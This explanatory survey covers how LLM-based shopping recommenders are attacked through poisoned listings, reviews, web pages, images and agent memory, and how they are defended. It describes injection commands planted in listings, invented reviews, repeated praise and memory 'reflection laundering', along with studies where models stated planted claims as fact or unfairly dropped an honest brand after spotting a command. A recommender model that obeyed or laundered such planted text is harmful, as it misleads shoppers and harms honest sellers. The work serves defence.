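# Defending retrieval-augmented and agentic recommenders against poisoned context and memory

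## What these recommenders read and who can write it

A recommender system picks the few items a person is likely to want from a catalogue too large to browse. Shops use such systems for products, and streaming services use them for films. For most of their history, they relied mainly on users' behaviour. A method called collaborative filtering compared records of what people had bought, rated or clicked on, and offered each person the things that people with similar records had chosen. Titles and descriptions played a small part, mostly for new items that nobody had bought yet.

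*GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how text went from a side signal to the main medium of recommendation with large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model receives the user's history, the items and the task as written language, and ranks the items based on that text. Sellers can therefore influence rankings more than before, whether by writing well or by cheating.

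In a retrieval-augmented recommender, a language model reads text retrieved for the request and then ranks items. In an agentic recommender, a language model also plans, calls tools such as a product search, and keeps memory between requests. The two categories overlap because most agentic recommenders include a retrieve-and-rank step.

### One request through a retrieval-augmented recommender

When a shopper asks for a quiet kettle, the system turns the request into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It has already embedded every listing in the catalogue. It then compares the request with each listing, usually by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings (1 when they point the same way, near 0 when the texts are unrelated), and keeps the *k* closest listings, with *k* set to ten in this example.

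Next the system copies the item text of the ten listings (titles, descriptions, tags and often reviews) into a single prompt, together with the shopper's request and an instruction to rank. The language model writes out an order:

ranking = LLM(request; text of listing 1, …, text of listing 10)

Real pipelines differ in how many items they retrieve and recommend. In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2025), the embedding search returned 50 films and the final step recommended 20. A seller's words affect the result twice, first when the search selects the items the model will see and again when the model ranks them.

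The tenth kettle belongs to a seller who opened an account a week ago and wants the kettle in the top three, where shoppers look. Its place at the end of the list is a disadvantage. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, that language models tend to favour items near the start of the candidate list. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used almost the same set-up, with ten candidates and an attacker who owns the last one. With its text unchanged, the last candidate reached the top three in 16.5% of test queries, compared with the 30% expected by chance.

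### Memory and reflection in an agentic recommender

Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2023) built *AgentCF*, the system that much of the later security research attacks or defends. It gives every user and every item an agent, which is a language model plus a stored text that the model reads before it acts. A user agent's short-term memory is a paragraph on the person's current tastes, and its long-term memory holds older versions of that paragraph. An item agent has a single memory, which begins as little more than a title and a category.

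The language model itself never changes. All the learning happens in the stored text, through a loop that runs over each person's real purchase history:

1. The system shows the user agent two items, one that the real person bought and a popular one that the person did not buy. The agent picks one and explains the choice.
2. The system compares the pick with the purchase record.
3. After a wrong pick, the user agent rewrites its short-term memory, and the old version goes into long-term memory.
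4. The agent of the item that the person really bought rewrites its own memory in the light of the same exchange.

The loop repeats until the agent picks correctly or runs out of rounds. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a user's memory mentions both guitar rock and dance pop, and the agent picks a Prince collection, but the person had bought *Highway to Hell*. After the rewrite, the user's memory includes a love of classic rock's raw energy and a new dislike of pop, and the album's memory describes it as a good choice for fans of energetic guitar music.

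Steps 3 and 4 are reflection, and storing the result is write-back. Together they add information about an item's buyers to the item's memory, where the next user agent to encounter the item reads it. This is collaborative filtering done through text. To rank items, the model receives the user's short-term memory and the memories of the candidate items. Some versions add passages from long-term memory or the memories of items bought earlier.

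Implementations differ in whether they update a rejected item's memory, which matters to honest sellers. Zhang and colleagues left that memory alone because the model's updates tended to be too critical of the item's faults. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that updates both items' descriptions, so an item can get a worse description merely by losing a comparison.

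AgentCF is a research system that its designers tested on samples of 100 users, but commercial products already use memory. OpenAI's ChatGPT shopping tool combines a user's preferences and earlier chats with prices, specifications and reviews from public websites, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT shopping tool promises ‘in-depth’ research*.

### Where outside text enters

A single recommender can have many entry points for poisoned content. Amazon says its shopping assistant, which it renamed from Rufus to Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, draws on sources that include the product catalogue, customer reviews, community questions and answers, information from across the web and each customer's own shopping activity. ChatGPT's shopping research reads product pages directly on retail sites, and OpenAI says it avoids low-quality or spammy ones. OpenAI also says shoppers can upload images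 to ChatGPT to find similar items. PPC Land's *How ChatGPT product results are selected, displayed and ranked* lists structured records from outside data providers as another source.

| Where text enters | Who can write there | What it might be in the kettle request |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's title, description and tags | The seller, at almost any time; on some sites users add tags too | "Whisper-quiet boil" in the tenth listing |
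| Reviews, questions and answers | Buyers, and anyone who can open an account or pay someone who has one | A dozen short notes of praise under a week-old listing |
| Knowledge-base records | Data providers, manufacturers and platform staff, often from figures that sellers file | A noise level in decibels |
| Open web pages | Anyone | A blog's ranking of quiet kettles, or a forum thread |
| User uploads | The shopper, and whoever made the file that the shopper uploads | A kitchen photograph saved from a social feed |
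| Memory | The recommender, working from any of the sources above | "This user avoids noisy appliances" |

Sellers have the easiest access to what these recommenders read. As Yang and colleagues note, merchants normally maintain their own titles and descriptions through tools the platform provides. A dishonest edit therefore goes through the same tools as a typo correction. The open web is harder to judge. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI ChatGPT Shopping Research Tool Asks You Questions First* reports that the tool may treat user experiences on sites such as Reddit as more trustworthy than reviews on product pages, and that teaching the model to recognise genuine, unpaid reviews has proved difficult.

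In *Poison-RAG*, Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025) tested how far an edit to item text moves a ranking, using 365 users and 3,079 films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The attacker could change only a film's tags and see only the resulting recommendations, and aimed to push popular films down and obscure ones up. The researchers measured the hit rate, the share of cases in which a film the user liked appeared in the list.

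Changing one tag per film, chosen to suit that film, lowered the hit rate for popular films from 0.3229 to 0.3021 at the search stage and from 0.2708 to 0.2552 after the language model reranked the list. These effects are small, but they were much larger in a second version of the catalogue, enriched with machine-written descriptions and tags. In that version, the hit rate after reranking fell from 0.3594 to 0.1719. The enrichment helped films of middling popularity but, on these numbers, protected popular films poorly.

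Promotion mostly failed. The hit rate for obscure films fell after the edits, and popular films gained when the attacker drew tags from one common pool for the whole catalogue. The same group's later work with rewritten descriptions gave mixed results. With about a tenth of the words changed, one variant moved its targets from an average rank of 7.00 to 4.67, while another pushed them back to 8.25. Metadata edits do shift rankings, but a seller who edits without checking the ranking may well lower an item's position. Yu and colleagues found that a seller who can try a text, look at the ranking and revise does far better.

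### Four kinds of poisoned text

Poisoned text is text that someone plants to change what the recommender ranks or remembers. The crudest kind is a sentence in a listing that tells the language model how to order the results. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the system's instructions and the seller's description as one stream of words.

Persuasive text can raise a product's rank without giving the model any instructions. Yu and colleagues generated a text for a car engine hose listing that told a first-person story of trying several brands, criticized rivals by name and ended with a verdict. The hose moved from tenth place to first. Across their test set, invented reviews of this sort put the target product in the top three 66.7% of the time, and step-by-step arguments for the product did so 47.0% of the time, compared with a baseline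 of 16.5%. The attacker could revise each text up to five times against the ranker. The ranker was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems.

Newer models are still vulnerable. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested recommender agents with added cues of authority, marketing and popularity. When the agents chose between academic papers, cues such as a famous affiliation cut accuracy by as much as 32.5%, with Gemini 3 Pro affected most. The study also found significant effects in shopping tasks.

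A third kind supplies evidence that is false or merely repeated. The kettle seller might state a noise level that no one has measured, or have a dozen accounts post the same praise. Repetition alone can raise an item's rank. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *ANTIDOTE*, collected reviews from two large Chinese shopping sites and found that only about 20% of the text, by length, concerned any concrete attribute of the product. They then added one sentence of generic praise to a growing share of the reviews for whichever item the model had ranked last. On both models tested, the item's average rank across 20 product categories improved with each increase. The added sentences contained no facts about the product and no instructions to the model. Because honest reviews contain so much of the same sort of praise, each addition is hard to detect on its own.

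The last kind is text planted in memory for later use. It need not affect the current request, so the harm can come days or weeks later. Wang and colleagues describe DrunkAgent, an attack that uses wording in an item's text to disrupt memory updates and leave a lasting bias towards that item. The planted material can also be a picture. In *Visual Inception*, Qian (2026) used an ordinary user account to upload photographs with alterations too slight to notice, which stayed in memory until a related request recalled them. In a mock shop with no defence, 85.1% of the final recommendations then matched the attacker's goal.

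One text can belong to several of these kinds. The hose story is persuasion, but it also reports product tests that never happened, and an agentic recommender might store it in memory. A defence that looks only for commands would fail to flag the story.

### How reflection turns a claim into a preference

Memory adds a problem that a single ranking does not have, because reflection rewrites what memory stores. *Virus Cascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem reflection laundering, in which the reflection step restates an outsider's claim as the user's own taste.

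Suppose, for example, that the seller writes in the kettle's description that people in small flats come to value a silent kitchen above everything else. An account the seller controls then buys the kettle. When the system asks its agents to explain the purchase, the best explanation available is the one in the description, so the item's memory gains a line saying that the kettle suits people who prize silence. Later, an honest shopper's agent reads that line while comparing kettles. If the shopper buys this kettle, perhaps because it was cheap, the agent also reflects on the purchase and may add to the shopper's memory: "I value near-silent appliances above price." The sentence is in the first person, sits in the shopper's own profile and doesn't mention the seller. Someone searching the memory for advertising would find an ordinary preference, and the agent would start from it when the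 shopper next asked for a fan or a dishwasher.

AgentCF was designed partly to produce this spread. Zhang and colleagues planted an unusual preference in one user agent to see whether it would spread to others. Over successive interactions, it appeared in the memories of other agents with similar buying habits, growing weaker the further it went. They presented this as a success because genuine preferences are meant to spread this way, but an attacker can use the same channel.

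Rewriting can also weaken an attack. When Hu and colleagues adapted a self-copying attack to AgentCF, they expected lower infection rates than in the original work because the reflection step partly removes the planted text. Hao and colleagues likewise argue that text relying on odd spellings or other surface tricks is unlikely to survive rewriting. A plausible reason for liking something survives best and is also the hardest to tell from a real preference.

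### How to measure an attack and a defence

The most direct measure of harm is the exposure rate, E@K, which is the fraction of ordinary users whose top K recommendations contain the attacker's item. If 120 of 1,000 shoppers find the week-old kettle in their top three, E@3 is 0.12. The figure needs a baseline, since some of those shoppers would have seen the kettle without the attack.

Attack success is a looser term, so two papers can both report 80% success and mean quite different things. Yu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the target ends in the top three. Their count of blocked attacks includes only those that had lifted the target there from below. Hu and colleagues use the same phrase for the share of honest agents whose memory contains the planted content. Qian reports two figures, the 85.1% above and a stricter 82.3% that counts only the cases traceable to the poisoned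 memory.

Detectors are measured by recall, the share of poisoned texts they flag, and by false positive rate, the share of honest texts they flag. A low false positive rate can still hurt many people. In a catalogue with a million honest listings and a thousand poisoned ones, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 900 poisoned listings and 10,000 honest ones, so more than nine in ten flags would fall on honest sellers.

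A defence can also make the recommendations worse for everyone. Researchers check this with the hit rate and NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the list. With one relevant item at position *p*, NDCG is 1/log₂(*p* + 1), which gives 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and about 0.29 for tenth.

Neither of these shows which sellers the defence harms. Displacement of honest items does, by measuring the share of honest items that a defence pushes out of the top positions. The false positive rate misses this harm whenever a defence flags nobody. For example, a system that rewrites all ten kettle descriptions before ranking them flags no sellers, but it may drop an honest kettle from second place to sixth because the rewrite left out the one detail that mattered.

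### What the attacker may know

These numbers all depend on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which changes will help, while a black-box attacker sees only what the service shows to the public. Most research on recommenders assumes a black-box attacker, which is realistic for a merchant. Hao and colleagues describe a merchant who can read public listings and reviews, edit one product's description, run a small number of accounts and see the recommendations those accounts receive. This merchant cannot read any stored memories, even those of the merchant's own accounts.

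A black-box attacker, who cannot see inside the model, can still improve an attack by trial and error. The kettle seller can ask the shopping assistant for a quiet kettle, note where the listing ranks, change a sentence and ask again. Yu and colleagues allow their attacker to do this against a ranker, but assume that the attacker does not know the defence. This assumption makes a defence look stronger than it would against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence or probes it until its behaviour is clear, then writes text that gets past it. Shoppers also read the listing, which limits the seller even without platform enforcement, because a description that gets the kettle recommended but puts off buyers will not sell it.

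## Keeping instructions apart from item text

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes how a command hidden in a product listing can override a language model's ranking instructions. Defences range from marking where the listing's text begins and ends to withholding that text from the model that ranks the items.

### Marking item text inside the prompt

The easiest defence to deploy changes only the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to show a model which words came from outside. Delimiting puts symbols before and after the listing, with an instruction never to obey anything between them. Datamarking replaces every space in the listing with an unusual character, so "boils in three minutes" becomes "boils^in^three^minutes" and every word is marked as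 outside text. Encoding converts the whole listing into a code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it works.

Each of the 1,000 synthetic documents in one test contained a command to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, the command succeeded in roughly 50 to 60% of cases. A written warning barely lowered this rate. Delimiters cut it by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0%.

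Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests, but encoding did because the model made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 handled encoded text well. Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiters, since a seller who learns the symbols can type them into a listing. Datamarking has the same weakness unless the shop first strips the marking character from all item text. Base64 also makes text a third longer, which matters when the model has to read ten listings with reviews.

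These results come from 2023 models against a very simple attack. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a reason to expect weaker results elsewhere. The Google team inserted marks into emails every eight characters and found that the marks worked mainly by breaking up the tokens (the word fragments a model reads) of phrases that trigger obedience. They expected the defence to work poorly in some languages. It probably also does little against a mild sentence such as "Anyone who wants a quiet kettle should see this one first", which contains no stock phrase to break up.

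### A lower-ranked channel for retrieved text

A model provider can go further and give outside text its own channel. Many models receive input as separate messages with roles, and OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy that ranks system messages first, then developer, user and tool messages. Retrieved listings belong in the tool role because it has the lowest priority.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Going down the roles in order, let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i. Then:

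Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response lies in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Under an instruction hierarchy, the model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only where it is compatible with everything above it. A shop gets more protection from this rule if its system message states ranking criteria. Suppose the message asks only for a ranking of ten kettles, and the tenth listing contains a command to rank it first. Many rankings put that kettle first, so on a literal reading the command conflicts with nothing and the model can follow it. If the message says to rank by measured noise and then by price, only one order is possible (ties aside), so the command should have no effect.

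Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between messages from higher- and lower-ranked roles. An attacker model wrote the lower-ranked messages, and a short program checked whether each response still obeyed the higher-ranked ones. On an internal set of injection attacks against agents, the model's robustness score rose from 0.44 to 1.00. The success rate of paid human testers, who could revise their attempts, fell from 36.2% to 11.7%. The testers attempted tasks such as extracting a password, so this figure does not carry over directly to product ranking.

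The training slightly reduced the quality of ordinary chat. The model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Extra measures such as repeating the instructions after the untrusted text helped the original GPT-5-Mini, but on the newly trained model they reduced capability by more than their benefit justified, and some made it less robust. A shop that changes models should therefore retest its prompt defences and drop any that no longer help.

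### Models trained to ignore commands in data

Most later training defences build on work that began with two open methods, *StruQ* (2024) and *SecAlign* (2024). *StruQ* put the trusted prompt and the untrusted data into separate parts of a structured query and trained models to follow instructions only in the first part. *SecAlign* planted a second instruction in the data and trained the model to prefer an answer to the real instruction over an answer to the planted one. Computer-optimised attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often against SecAlign as against StruQ.

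*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested StruQ and SecAlign on more varied tasks and found both weaker than the earlier results suggested. Optimised attacks scored above 0.80 out of 1 against StruQ on two benchmarks and 0.72 against SecAlign on one of them.

SecAlign also made the models it protected less useful. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama 3.3 70B and tested the model on AgentDojo, where agents use tools for everyday jobs such as adjusting a rent payment. The share of jobs completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. In training, SecAlign had always planted the command at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, which was often the user's own request. Meta-SecAlign plants about half the commands at the beginning and uses the model's own answers as training examples.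 With these changes, the model completed 84.5% of the jobs, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% on the undefended model.

In one of their comparisons, which matters for shops that rent a commercial model, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded only 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, a benchmark where the planted instruction is usually a harmless extra task, the rates were 52.6% and 74.6%. An instruction to rank a kettle first resembles a harmless extra task more than a theft, so a model's good record on agent security tests may overstate how well it would protect a ranking.

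Meta-SecAlign in turn gave way to persistent attackers. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trace part of the problem to the training objective, which keeps the defended model close to the original model's behaviour on poisoned inputs, where the original obeys the attacker. They changed the reference point:

defended model's answers to the text with a planted command ≈ original model's answers to the same text without it

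This is possible during training because the researchers planted the commands themselves and still have the clean text. They also trained on much stronger attacks, each the best of 240 attempts. On AgentDojo, with attackers allowed 800 attempts per task, the attack success rate against Qwen3.6-27B (an open model) was 8.8%, down from 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign. Nine tests of ordinary ability showed no noticeable loss. Training took seven hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips with ready-made attack data, and the defence adds no overhead to each request afterwards.

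*ASIDE* (2025) builds the separation into the model's architecture. It applies a fixed rotation to the numbers that represent each data token, so that later layers can distinguish data from instructions. All these methods need the recommender to label the text correctly, so they don't protect a shop that pastes reviews into the user's message.

### When a detected command sinks an honest brand

A model that resists commands can still produce a bad ranking. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and counted how often one brand, Edifier, appeared in the top two recommendations. Four of the documents were about Edifier, and in one of these Paeng planted a command to recommend the brand. The command raised Edifier's rate from 17% to 40% with GPT-4o mini, but lowered it from 54% to 8% with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

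Ignoring the planted sentence would have left the rates unchanged. Ignoring the whole document would also have done less harm, at least on Opus. When Paeng replaced that document with a review of another brand, Edifier still reached the top two in 28% of trials. When the document contained the command, added length and sales talk, Edifier never appeared in 50 trials, although its other three documents were untouched. A rival could exploit this by planting a command in a blog post or review about a competitor. Paeng treats this as a possibility because the experiment had no search stage and covered one product category in Korean.

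Prompt changes recovered only part of the loss. On Opus, warnings about manipulation raised the rate from 8% to between 12% and 20%. A list of objective criteria such as battery life, water resistance and price, without any warning, raised it to 36%, and the same list brought Sonnet back to 22%. When the prompt asked for a verdict on each document, Opus flagged the command every time and wrote in 96% of trials that it would judge the products on their merits, but it placed Edifier in the top two in only 4% of trials.

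The shop is therefore better off deleting a detected command before the ranking model reads the document than telling the model to ignore it. It should also check whether honest items have been displaced, because a test that looks only for successful promotions would count Edifier's disappearance as a success for the defence.

### Passing typed fields instead of text

The strongest separation keeps the seller's text away from the model that makes the decisions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a dual-model pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and its answers reach the privileged model only if they meet strict constraints.

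The design chosen for a product recommender is a simpler variant called map-reduce. A separate model call reads each document, and a final step combines the results. That final step can be ordinary code or a model that receives only checked values.

Suppose a shopper asks for a quiet kettle that costs under £50 and holds at least 1.5 litres. A typed-field recommender could handle the request like this:

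1. The planning model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a form with three fields: price in whole pounds from 0 to 500, capacity in tenths of a litre from 0 to 30, and noise in decibels from 0 to 100 or "not stated".
2. For each of the ten listings, a fresh call to the quarantined model fills in the form. The call sees only that listing.
3. Ordinary code checks the type and range of every answer and throws away anything else.
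4. The planning model, or a plain sorting rule, orders the ten rows of numbers. The shop adds titles and pictures only when it displays the result.

| Text in the tenth listing | Field | What reaches the ranking step |
|---|---|---|
| "£35, reduced this week" | Price | 35 |
| "Family-size 1.7 litre jug" | Capacity | 17 |
| "54 dB at full boil" | Noise | 54 |
| A paragraph on how small households love this kettle | None | Nothing |
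| A sentence telling the model to rank the kettle first | None | Nothing |

The quarantined model may well obey the last sentence, but the form has no field where it could repeat the command. The form also needs the option "not stated", because without it the model would have to invent a number when the text gives none. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, similarly instructs its quarantined model to use an explicit failure value when the text does not contain the answer.

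*Trident* (2026) measures in bits how much influence can leak through such a form. It counts each answer toward a total limit: 1 bit for a yes or no, log₂ k for a choice among k categories, and log₂(N + 1) for a whole number from 0 to N. Free text counts as zero because the planner never sees it. The kettle form allows log₂ 501 + log₂ 31 + log₂ 102, or about 21 bits per listing. That is far too little to carry a paragraph of instructions, but the noise field can still hold a false value, such as 38 decibels when the true figure is 54.

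CaMeL, a 2025 system, extends the dual-model pattern to agents that act on what they read. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, which an interpreter runs. When the quarantined model extracts a value, the interpreter tags it with its sources and with who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks those tags against a policy. A shop's policy could let a listing supply a price but never a delivery address. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks while keeping comparable task performance. An agent can also store such tags with the claims in its memory, which helps with later clean-up.

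### What typed fields cost

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for agents that browse websites. The defence hides untrusted parts of a page behind labelled boxes. The agent can ask a quarantined model about any box, but the answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. On ten mock sites, including a shop, none of the planted attacks succeeded. The three agents tested completed as many tasks with the defence as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost per task.

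How much the boxes hide depends on who writes the listings. Nikolić and colleagues trust a shop's official product listings but not content the site's owner cannot vouch for, including reviews and listings gathered from third parties. On a marketplace where outside sellers write the listings, the boxes would therefore hide most of the product text, and the agent would have to ask many more questions to learn about the goods.

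Their tasks also had definite answers, such as sorting products by name, so the results provide little evidence of how well a system can recommend from typed fields alone. Reducing a kettle's description to typed fields loses relatively little, but if a reviewer writes that the hum is low and the switch snaps loudly, a form with one noise field omits the switch. An honest seller who never measured the noise gets "not stated" and may rank below a rival who invented a figure. For novels or films, most of the information needed for a good recommendation is in the prose. AgentCF would lose even more because its memories are all free text.

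A designer can recover some of this by adding a field for judgement, such as a score from 1 to 5 for how well the kettle suits a small flat. But the quarantined model has to read the sales talk to fill in the score, so the sales talk can still influence it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that dual-model designs guarantee which actions run and in what order, but do not stop untrusted text from shaping the values those actions use. In a recommender, those values determine the ranking.

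Separate calls do prevent a seller from lowering a competitor's score. The invented review of the engine hose criticised rival brands by name, but if each call reads one listing and fills in one row, that criticism cannot affect the rivals' rows. A seller can still exaggerate the merits of its own product.

### Why separation does not stop false claims

In principle, a defender can remove a command without losing anything, because the right ranking is the same with or without it. SecPO's training target depends on this. No such target exists for a claim about noise, because a true claim should change the ranking, and a model that ignored it would be a worse recommender.

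Untrusted data influences a model's actions even in normal use. In an example from Chen, Peng and colleagues, a user asked their defended model to check the rating of newly bought running shoes and to buy a different pair if it was below 4.0. The model read a rating of 3.2 in untrusted shop data, found a pair rated 4.4 and bought it. That was correct behaviour, but a forged 4.4 would have led to the same purchase. Chen, Peng and colleagues expect attackers to move from forceful commands to subtle wording and misleading information. They say such attacks are harder to train against because people fall for them too.

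Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, measured how far claims can move a ranking. They asked two production models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels, wildlife tours and vegan pizza places in named cities, and saved the pages the models' searches found. They then edited one page and gave the whole set back in the same order, so only the edited text differed. They supplied the pages through Anthropic's dedicated channel for search results, so the retrieved text was already separate from the user's request.

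Each trial used one of 23 kinds of edit. Another model wrote the edit, saw the resulting rank and could try up to 20 times. The chosen business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, but never in 160 runs with unedited pages. When Caville and colleagues replayed the 62 successful edits ten times each in fresh sessions, the business came first at a mean rate of 0.805. The rate was higher on Haiku (0.936) than on Sonnet (0.583).

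The 62 successes come from two stages. In the first, all 23 kinds of edit were tried on two queries and succeeded in 40 of 92 trials. In the second, eight kinds that had done well were tried on two new queries and succeeded in 22 of 32 trials. The overall success rate of one half therefore gives more weight to the better kinds of edit.

Plain ranking claims and planted "best of" lists generally did better than commands. In the visible text of the page, claims put the promoted item first in 10 of 12 trials, and commands did so in 2 of 12. Claims also did better in the labels attached to links and images, although neither form affected Sonnet when the researchers encoded those labels. Sonnet sometimes recognised a command and named the page it came from, but neither model consistently identified the claims as manipulation. Paeng found the same contrast on Sonnet 4.6, where persuasive wording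 alone raised Edifier's rate from 26% to 70% and a command cut it to 8%.

In one trial, a tour operator began outside the list. General praise got it only a passing mention, but invented review figures moved it to first place. While the operator was second, the model's answer attributed the figures to the business with phrases such as "markets itself as". Once it was first, the answer stated them as fact, so a traveller could no longer tell that the claim came from the operator.

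The study covers one provider, because Caville and colleagues needed to replay exact page text as search results and found no way to do this in the OpenAI and Google interfaces they examined. It also did not test live retrieval, where an edited page might drop out of the search results or a filter might remove the edit before the model read it. The 124 trials come from only eight query-model pairings. Because the edits could contain false statements, the results do not show what truthful marketing could achieve.

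Caville and colleagues suggest that a recommender could discount a ranking found on a single page if independent sources do not support it, and could combine this with tests for persuasive language. They did not try either. Both would act on claims that still get through when instructions are kept apart from item text. The first requires the recommender to know who wrote each page and whether pages that agree are independent.

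## Weighting sources by credibility

A shop cannot stop sellers from making claims, but it can decide how much each claim counts, for example by giving every source a credibility weight, a number that scales how much the source's text counts in the ranking. If the week-old kettle's listing states 38 decibels, the weight depends on what the shop knows about the account behind the listing, however convincing the sentence sounds.

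### Where the number comes from

A marketplace already holds much of the evidence of a source's credibility because it opens the accounts and processes the orders, but a dishonest seller can pay to obtain each signal.

| Signal | What the shop checks | How a dishonest seller could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified purchase | The reviewer's order record | Pay people to buy the kettle, then refund them |
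| Account age | The registration date | Buy an old account, or open several and wait |
| Past accuracy | Earlier claims against returns, complaints or tests | Tell the truth for a year, then lie about one product |
| Independence from the seller | Shared owners, addresses or payment details | Use a partner with no visible link |
| Agreement with other sources | Whether other pages make the same claim | Write the other pages too |

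The shop then has to combine the signals. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, use three levels, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and let the weakest signal decide:

credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1), S)

R is the text's relevance to the request, T is its age and S is the reliability of its source. With an age threshold of one year, a perfectly relevant laboratory test from 18 months ago gets min(3 − 1, 3) = 2. If the shop gives sellers a low reliability rating as sources on their own goods, the seller's description gets 1, however recent, relevant or well worded it is.

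Agreement between documents is the easiest credibility signal to collect, since it needs no account records. *CrEst* (2025) estimates a document's credibility from its distance to the other retrieved documents, without human labels. Near-copies lie close together, so a seller who wrote several similar documents could probably raise all their scores.

A shop that sets credibility weights may also have a stake in the result, and could set them to favour itself. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' choices of Amazon seller with those of Amazon's own algorithm for picking the default seller. The models put more emphasis on price and ratings, while Amazon's algorithm heavily favoured offers that Amazon itself sold or shipped.

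### What a newcomer pays

The simplest place to apply the weight is the search stage, before the language model reads anything:

score = relevance × credibility^α

The exponent α sets how strongly credibility affects the score. At α = 0 credibility has no effect, and at α = 1 halving the credibility halves the score.

| Listing | Relevance | Credibility | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 1 |
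|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week-old kettle | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Established kettle | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The established kettle overtakes the new one once α passes about 0.15. The shop wants this result if the new seller is lying about the noise. But an honest newcomer with the best kettle in the catalogue would have the same credibility, 0.4, and the same score, 0.57. Even a listing that matched the request perfectly would score only 0.63 at α = 0.5, which is below any listing with credibility 0.9 and relevance above 0.67. Raising every newcomer's credibility to 0.7 would bring both the honest and the dishonest seller's kettles almost level with the established one, at 0.75. The two sellers have the same history, so any weight based only on history will be the same for both.

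Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, measured a similar penalty in 12 models working as search agents for shopping, hotels and academic papers. These models had no credibility weights, but each favoured some websites over others. The researchers compared pairs of items where one met an extra requirement and the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, agents chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, they chose it 2% of the time. In a separate test with equally suitable products, a product with the same title and text was chosen 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it was labelled as coming from a favoured site. The sources were whole websites, such as Walmart and eBay, so the loss to a new seller within one marketplace could be larger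 or smaller.

Missing facts made the preference stronger. When a listing gave no price, agents sometimes justified choosing a favoured site by saying it was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the favoured site's share by 2.8 to 28.3 points, depending on the model. A shop can therefore help newcomers by collecting the same basic facts for every listing.

A recommender can also accept a guarantee in place of a track record. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market in which buyers can challenge products sold under a warranty. A promise to refund anyone whose kettle is louder than listed would cost an honest seller little, but a seller who claimed 38 decibels for a 54-decibel kettle could owe every buyer a refund.

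### Getting the language model to use the weight

A shop can also keep the search order unchanged and pass the credibility weight to the ranking model. The simplest way is to put a label such as "low credibility" beside each text. Pan and colleagues tested such labels on 480 news questions, with fake articles making up half to three-quarters of the supplied text. Labels raised ChatGPT's score from 0.231 to 0.408, but reranking the articles without labels did slightly better, at 0.427. On the largest Llama 2 model, labels lowered the score from 0.430 to 0.279.

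Training a model to use credibility labels helped more than adding the labels alone. Pan and colleagues built about 15,000 examples in which every document or sentence carried a credibility label. They gave GPT-3.5 the correct answer to each example and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account, then trained the model to produce such explanations. This method, called credibility-aware generation, raised Mistral-7B's score on the news questions from 0.315 with labels alone to 0.613.

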